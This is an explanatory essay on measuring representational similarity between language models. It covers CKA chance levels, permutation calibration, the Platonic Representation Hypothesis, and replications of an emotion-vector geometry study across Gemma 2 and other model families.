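A CKA of 0.96 looks like near-identity, but random data can produce it. Take n items with p coordinates each, drawn independently for two models from a standard normal distribution. Each diagonal entry of K and L is then about p, and the other entries average 0 with a standard deviation of √p. The squares in each table add up to about np² on the diagonal and n²p elsewhere. In the numerator, the off-diagonal products cancel on average, which leaves np² from the diagonal. So

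CKA ≈ np² / (np² + n²p) = p / (p + n)

For 171 items and 4,608 dimensions, this is 0.96. The two tables look alike because each consists of a large diagonal and little else.

The formula also shows why bigger models can appear more similar to each other. With 1,024 items, the chance level is 0.50 for models with 1,024 dimensions and 0.80 for models with 4,096.

Real vectors vary more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level. If the principal components have shares s₁, s₂, ... of the variance, the effective number of dimensions is D = 1/(s₁² + s₂² + ...), called the participation ratio. When a researcher shuffles which item in one model goes with which item in the other, the average CKA is

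√(D<sub>A</sub>D<sub>B</sub>) / (n − 1)

For 171 random vectors in 4,608 dimensions, D is about 164, so the chance level is again 0.96. For the emotion vectors of six Gemma 2 models, Hollowell found participation ratios between 6.9 and 8.4, which give a chance level of 0.04 to 0.05. A CKA of 0.9 between two of these models would be strong evidence of similarity.

Small sets of concepts are more of a problem. Xing and colleagues computed CKA for their six emotions and found a median of 0.99 between models given the same source. Between different sources in the same model, the median was 0.90 and the minimum 0.69. Their variance shares imply a D of roughly 3 to 4.5, so shuffling the emotions would give a CKA of about 0.6 to 0.9, and a median of 0.90 across sources is little evidence of agreement. Their rank correlations between distances have a chance level of 0 and separate the two cases much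 more clearly, with 0.95 between models and 0.66 between sources.

The diagonal can also raise the score when researchers compare tables of cosines, because every diagonal entry is 1. Hollowell measures agreement by the cosine between two 171-by-171 tables. If the score includes the diagonal, the inflation is small, because many of the cosines between emotions are large, so the diagonal accounts for only 4% to 5% of the sum of squares. Without the diagonal, the similarity of 0.882 between Gemma's token embeddings and layer 31 would fall to about 0.876. For random vectors in 4,608 dimensions, the diagonal would account for 96% of the sum.

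A component common to all the activations can cause much larger errors. If the cosines in two unrelated tables average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the cosine between the tables is 0.999. Correlation avoids this by subtracting each table's average, but it can't remove every effect of a common component. Hollowell measured how strongly 500 neutral dialogues point along each of the 171 emotion vectors. The correlation between the readings from the base 9B model and those from its instruction-tuned version was 0.9993. After Hollowell subtracted each model's mean activation, the correlation fell to −0.12, but it was still 0.83 for the 2B pair and 0.95 for the 27B pair.

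### Correcting for chance

Debiased CKA removes the diagonal from both tables and adjusts the centering to match, so that independent data score 0 on average. The adjustment is specific to CKA. A more general method comes from Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The researcher shuffles the items of one model a few hundred times, recomputes the score each time, and finds the threshold c that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

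(score − c) / (1 − c)

or 0 if the score is below c. With a threshold of 0.965, a raw CKA of 0.98 becomes 0.43 and a raw CKA of 0.96 becomes 0. In simulations, the results closely matched those of debiased CKA.

Calibration also has to cover the choice of layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. For models with 32 and 24 layers, that is the best of 768 scores. A permutation test on the maximum, using the same shuffle for every layer, again corrects for this. Gröger and colleagues show that calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result.

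A calibrated score above zero shows only that the two models' representations of the same items are related in some way. Two models that represented only the length of a text would score above zero.

### Do models converge on one representation?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality. Part of the evidence was that as language models improve, their representations of captions become more similar to vision models' representations of the corresponding images.

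Gröger and colleagues repeated this comparison for 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. The models' widths ranged from about 0.2 to 8 times the number of images. Over that range, CKA for evenly spread random data would rise from 0.16 to 0.89 by chance alone.

Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For a measure of shared neighbors, it stayed near 0.85. This measure counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbors in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever the width of the models.

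Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close together but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, a narrower version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Calibration removed most of the upward trend in the global measures, but this does not show that the models are globally dissimilar. The correlation of 0.45 is still positive, so the result is weak evidence for global convergence rather than evidence against it.

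A reply by Junwon You, Jang and colleagues (2026), *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argues that the comparison mixes up two differences. The neighbor measure is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The reply therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it links all the items into a single network with the smallest total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap was significant for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size.

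The tree partly reflects local structure, because the link between an item and its nearest neighbor always belongs to it. Each link can play this role for at most two items, so at least half of the tree's links join nearest neighbors. Agreement between trees is therefore partly agreement about neighbors, which helps explain why the two measures have a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

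The reply also tested what happens when shared links must have similar lengths. At a setting where a 10% difference in length cuts a link's weight to about 0.39, the neighbor measure kept 39% of its original value and the tree measure 35%. At a setting ten times stricter, both kept about 6%. Much of this drop comes from the strictness of the requirement itself, since few measurements of any kind agree to within 1%. Junwon You and colleagues acknowledge this and give more weight to the trend with model size, which also flattened as the requirement became stricter. Both studies thus support the claim that models converge on which items are neighbors, but not that they converge on exact distances.

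### Repeating the Claude study on Gemma 2 27B

Hollowell's September 2026 replication used a different model but kept every choice that Sofroniew and colleagues had disclosed. They had not released their stories or code, so Hollowell had to rebuild parts of the study.

| Step | Taken from the Claude study | Supplied by Hollowell |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion stories | Word list, topics, prompt and writer | 205,200 new stories |
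| Removing neutral directions | Prompt and 50% rule | 500 new neutral dialogues |
| Layer | "About two-thirds of the way through" | Layer 31 of 46 |
| Comparison with human ratings | The 45 rated words | PCA on all 171 words, then a comparison on the 45 |
| Direction of each axis | Not stated | Anchor words such as "furious" and "calm" |
| Checking the stories | Ten stories for each of 30 emotions | Rules for judging them |

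Hollowell read the 300 sampled stories and judged that 298 clearly expressed the intended emotion. Nobody else rated them, so agreement between readers is unknown.

Gemma's main correlations were close to Claude's, at 0.72 against 0.81 for valence and 0.67 against 0.66 for arousal. The two models differ in developer, architecture and whether they had instruction tuning, and each was tested on its own set of stories, so a gap between their results can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

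Hollowell nevertheless did not count arousal as replicated, because each axis also had to be stable across word lists and layers. With a short list, arousal no longer aligned with the second component, and its sign was unstable before layer 27. The original finding did not require this much stability. With the same word list and a comparable layer, Gemma reproduced Claude's arousal correlation almost exactly, and Sofroniew and colleagues had themselves noted that arousal lies along a mixture of the second and third components, depending on the layer. The broader claim that arousal is a fixed second axis did not replicate. Nobody has published the short-list test for Claude, so Claude might fail it too.

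To check whether the geometry also appears in text that Claude didn't write, Hollowell correlated the activity of each pair of emotion vectors across 831,703 tokens from 723 documents. These correlations matched the cosines between the vectors at 0.907, but the two measures are not fully independent. If activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between two vectors' activity would equal their cosine on any text, even for vectors with no meaning. A better baseline would be arbitrary vectors with the same cosines, pointing in other directions in Gemma's activation space.

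### Six Gemma models and a list of predictions

The September study had no preset numerical standard for success. For the October 2026 study, Hollowell registered predictions and floors (the smallest differences that would count as an effect) before collecting the data. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes.

| Model | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation | Variance on first component |
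|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 0.71 | 0.50 | 31.6% |
| 2B tuned | 0.76 | 0.36 | 31.9% |
| 9B base | 0.72 | 0.58 | 29.8% |
| 9B tuned | 0.78 | 0.55 | 29.2% |
| 27B base | 0.72 | 0.67 | 26.7% |
| 27B tuned | 0.77 | 0.58 | 27.3% |

All six models passed the main test, which required both correlations to be significant and the arousal correlation to be the weaker. The clearest failure was Hollowell's prediction that the first component's share of variance would rise with model size. The share fell by almost five percentage points in both series, against a floor of one point. Hollowell also predicted that instruction tuning would raise the arousal correlation, but tuning lowered it at every size. The results also didn't support a third prediction, that two versions of the same size would be more alike than models of different sizes.

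The floor for differences between correlations was 0.15, roughly one standard error for two independent correlations based on 45 words each. But every model's correlations use the same 45 words, so much of the sampling error cancels in the differences between them. The average changes from tuning, +0.056 for valence and −0.083 for arousal, are below the floor, yet each reliably kept its sign in a bootstrap that resampled the same words for all the models. Tuning could therefore have had an effect even though the changes are below the floor.

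The apparent growth of the arousal correlation with model size shows that a precise estimate can still depend on an arbitrary choice of layer. From 2B to 27B, the base models' correlation rose by 0.168, with p = 0.24 on the registered test and p = 0.00001 on an unregistered bootstrap. Hollowell had measured the 2B model at layer 17, rounding down from 17.33, which is two-thirds of its 26 layers. At layer 18, the registered alternative, the rise was only 0.012. Among the tuned models, the same change of layer reduced the rise from 0.215 to 0.119.

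Another effect exceeded its floor because of a single layer. Instruction tuning seemed to make the geometry more stable across the later layers, but the difference disappeared when Hollowell left out the last layer of the two 27B models.

### Finding an emotion in another model

Agreement between the tables of cosines from different Gemma models ranged from 0.992 to 0.996. To see how much of the gap from 1 was noise, Hollowell resampled each model's stories and compared the model with itself. Agreement was at least 0.9976 in 95% of these comparisons, so the differences between models are real but very small.

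For each of fifteen pairs of models, Hollowell then fitted a linear map from one model to the other on four-fifths of the emotions and used it to predict the second model's vectors for the rest. The map could rotate, reflect and rescale the whole arrangement but couldn't stretch it more in one direction than another, so it would succeed only if the two models arranged the emotions in much the same way. A prediction counted as correct if the nearest of the second model's 171 vectors belonged to the right emotion, which would happen by chance about once in 171 tries. All 171 predictions from the base 2B model to the base 27B model were correct. Across all fifteen pairs, only one of the 2,565 predictions was wrong.

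This is striking, especially since the list contains near-synonyms such as "afraid" and "scared". But both models read the same stories, so accidental features of the "afraid" stories could help match the two "afraid" vectors. Hollowell therefore split the 100 story topics in half and took each model's vectors from a different half. The nearest vector was still typically the one for the same emotion.

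A baseline without any language model did as well on the same split, matching 88% of the emotions by comparing the words used in the two halves of the stories. So the stories' vocabulary is enough to identify most of the emotions, and successful retrieval doesn't show that two models share anything beyond a representation of that vocabulary. The maps also worked on vectors built from the models' token embeddings, before any layer had run.

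### Other model families

Models from different developers give weaker but more independent evidence. In the June 2026 study by van der Ben and colleagues, the valence correlation peaked at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, but at very different depths. In Apertus, the correlation was near zero for the first half of the network and then rose. In Gemma-4-E4B, when tested with stories written by Apertus, it peaked early, fell to near zero by layer 18 of 42, and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers. A replication that fixed the layer at two-thirds of the depth, as Hollowell did, might have found almost no valence axis in Gemma-4-E4B.

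The geometry as a whole changed much less. CKA between any two of Gemma-4-E4B's layers was at least 0.73, even across the collapse, so the information about valence probably moved from the first component to others rather than disappearing. Likewise, a high CKA between two models doesn't guarantee that their first components represent the same thing.

Five of the six families of small models that Jeong compared correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.92, and the highest correlation was between two generations of Llama. The base version of Gemma 3 1B correlated at only about 0.20 with every other model. Jeong regards its representation as immature, but the invalid values in its later layers limited the choice of layer, which may partly explain the low correlation.

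The same study found that models with similar geometry can behave differently. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B were at opposite ends of two measures of compliance, yet their distances between emotion representations correlated at 0.81.

Xing and colleagues tested whether maps between models could match emotions that the maps had not been fitted to. In two of their models, Ministral 3 and Qwen3-VL, the vectors for the same emotion had cosines near zero before alignment. A rotation fitted to five emotions and tested on the sixth raised the average cosine to 0.31. If the shared mean had revealed the sixth emotion, the average would have been close to 1. For vectors extracted from photographs of faces, a map fitted to the two models' activations on ImageNet photographs gave an average cosine of 0.47, and one fitted to neutral faces gave 0.70.

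The ImageNet map is more convincing because it used neither the emotion vectors nor pictures of faces chosen for an emotion study. Xing and colleagues also averaged the vectors of three aligned models and mapped the result into two Gemma 3 models that were not included in the average. The mapped vectors changed how both models interpreted emotion, so the similarity extends to the vectors' effect on behavior.

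### What agreement leaves open

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the stories given to the six Gemma 2 models. If Claude writes about an emotion in a distinctive style, that style could help all six models separate the emotion in the same way. Splitting the stories by topic doesn't remove such habits of style, because Claude wrote both halves. This is a serious concern because the source had a large effect in the study by Xing and colleagues.

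The models also learned from much of the same text. As the month circles show, word counts alone can determine a geometry, so two networks that fit those counts should have similar geometries even if their layers work differently. Shared text is a good explanation of why language models represent emotions alike, and supporters of the Platonic hypothesis expect common data to produce common representations. But because of it, agreement between models doesn't show that the geometry reflects emotions themselves rather than how people write about them.

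Distillation also links some of the models more directly. Google trained the 2B and 9B models to imitate the outputs of a larger model, but trained the 27B model from scratch. The smaller models may therefore resemble each other partly because both were distilled, and a difference between 9B and 27B may reflect the training method rather than size. Distillation alone probably doesn't explain the fall in the first component's share of variance, since the share already falls between 2B and 9B, which were both distilled.

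The six Gemma models count as little more than one case for a claim about language models in general, because they share a tokenizer and training data, and a peculiarity of either could appear in all six. The fifteen pairs are all drawn from these six models, so they don't broaden the sample. If six models were independent and each was equally likely to change in either direction, the chance of all six rising would be 1 in 64, but this calculation doesn't apply to models so closely related. As with words and stories, testing more members of one family improves the estimate for that family but provides little evidence about others.

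Hollowell proposes repeating the analysis in a second family, fitting maps between the families, and testing at least one pair of models in each family on a second set of stories by a different writer. The stories would be responsible if the geometry changed with the writer in both families, and the models would be responsible if it changed only with the family. Neither result would show whether the geometry came from the models themselves or from their training text. Testing that would require models trained on different text, for example in languages with little shared vocabulary, and tested on stories written independently in each language.
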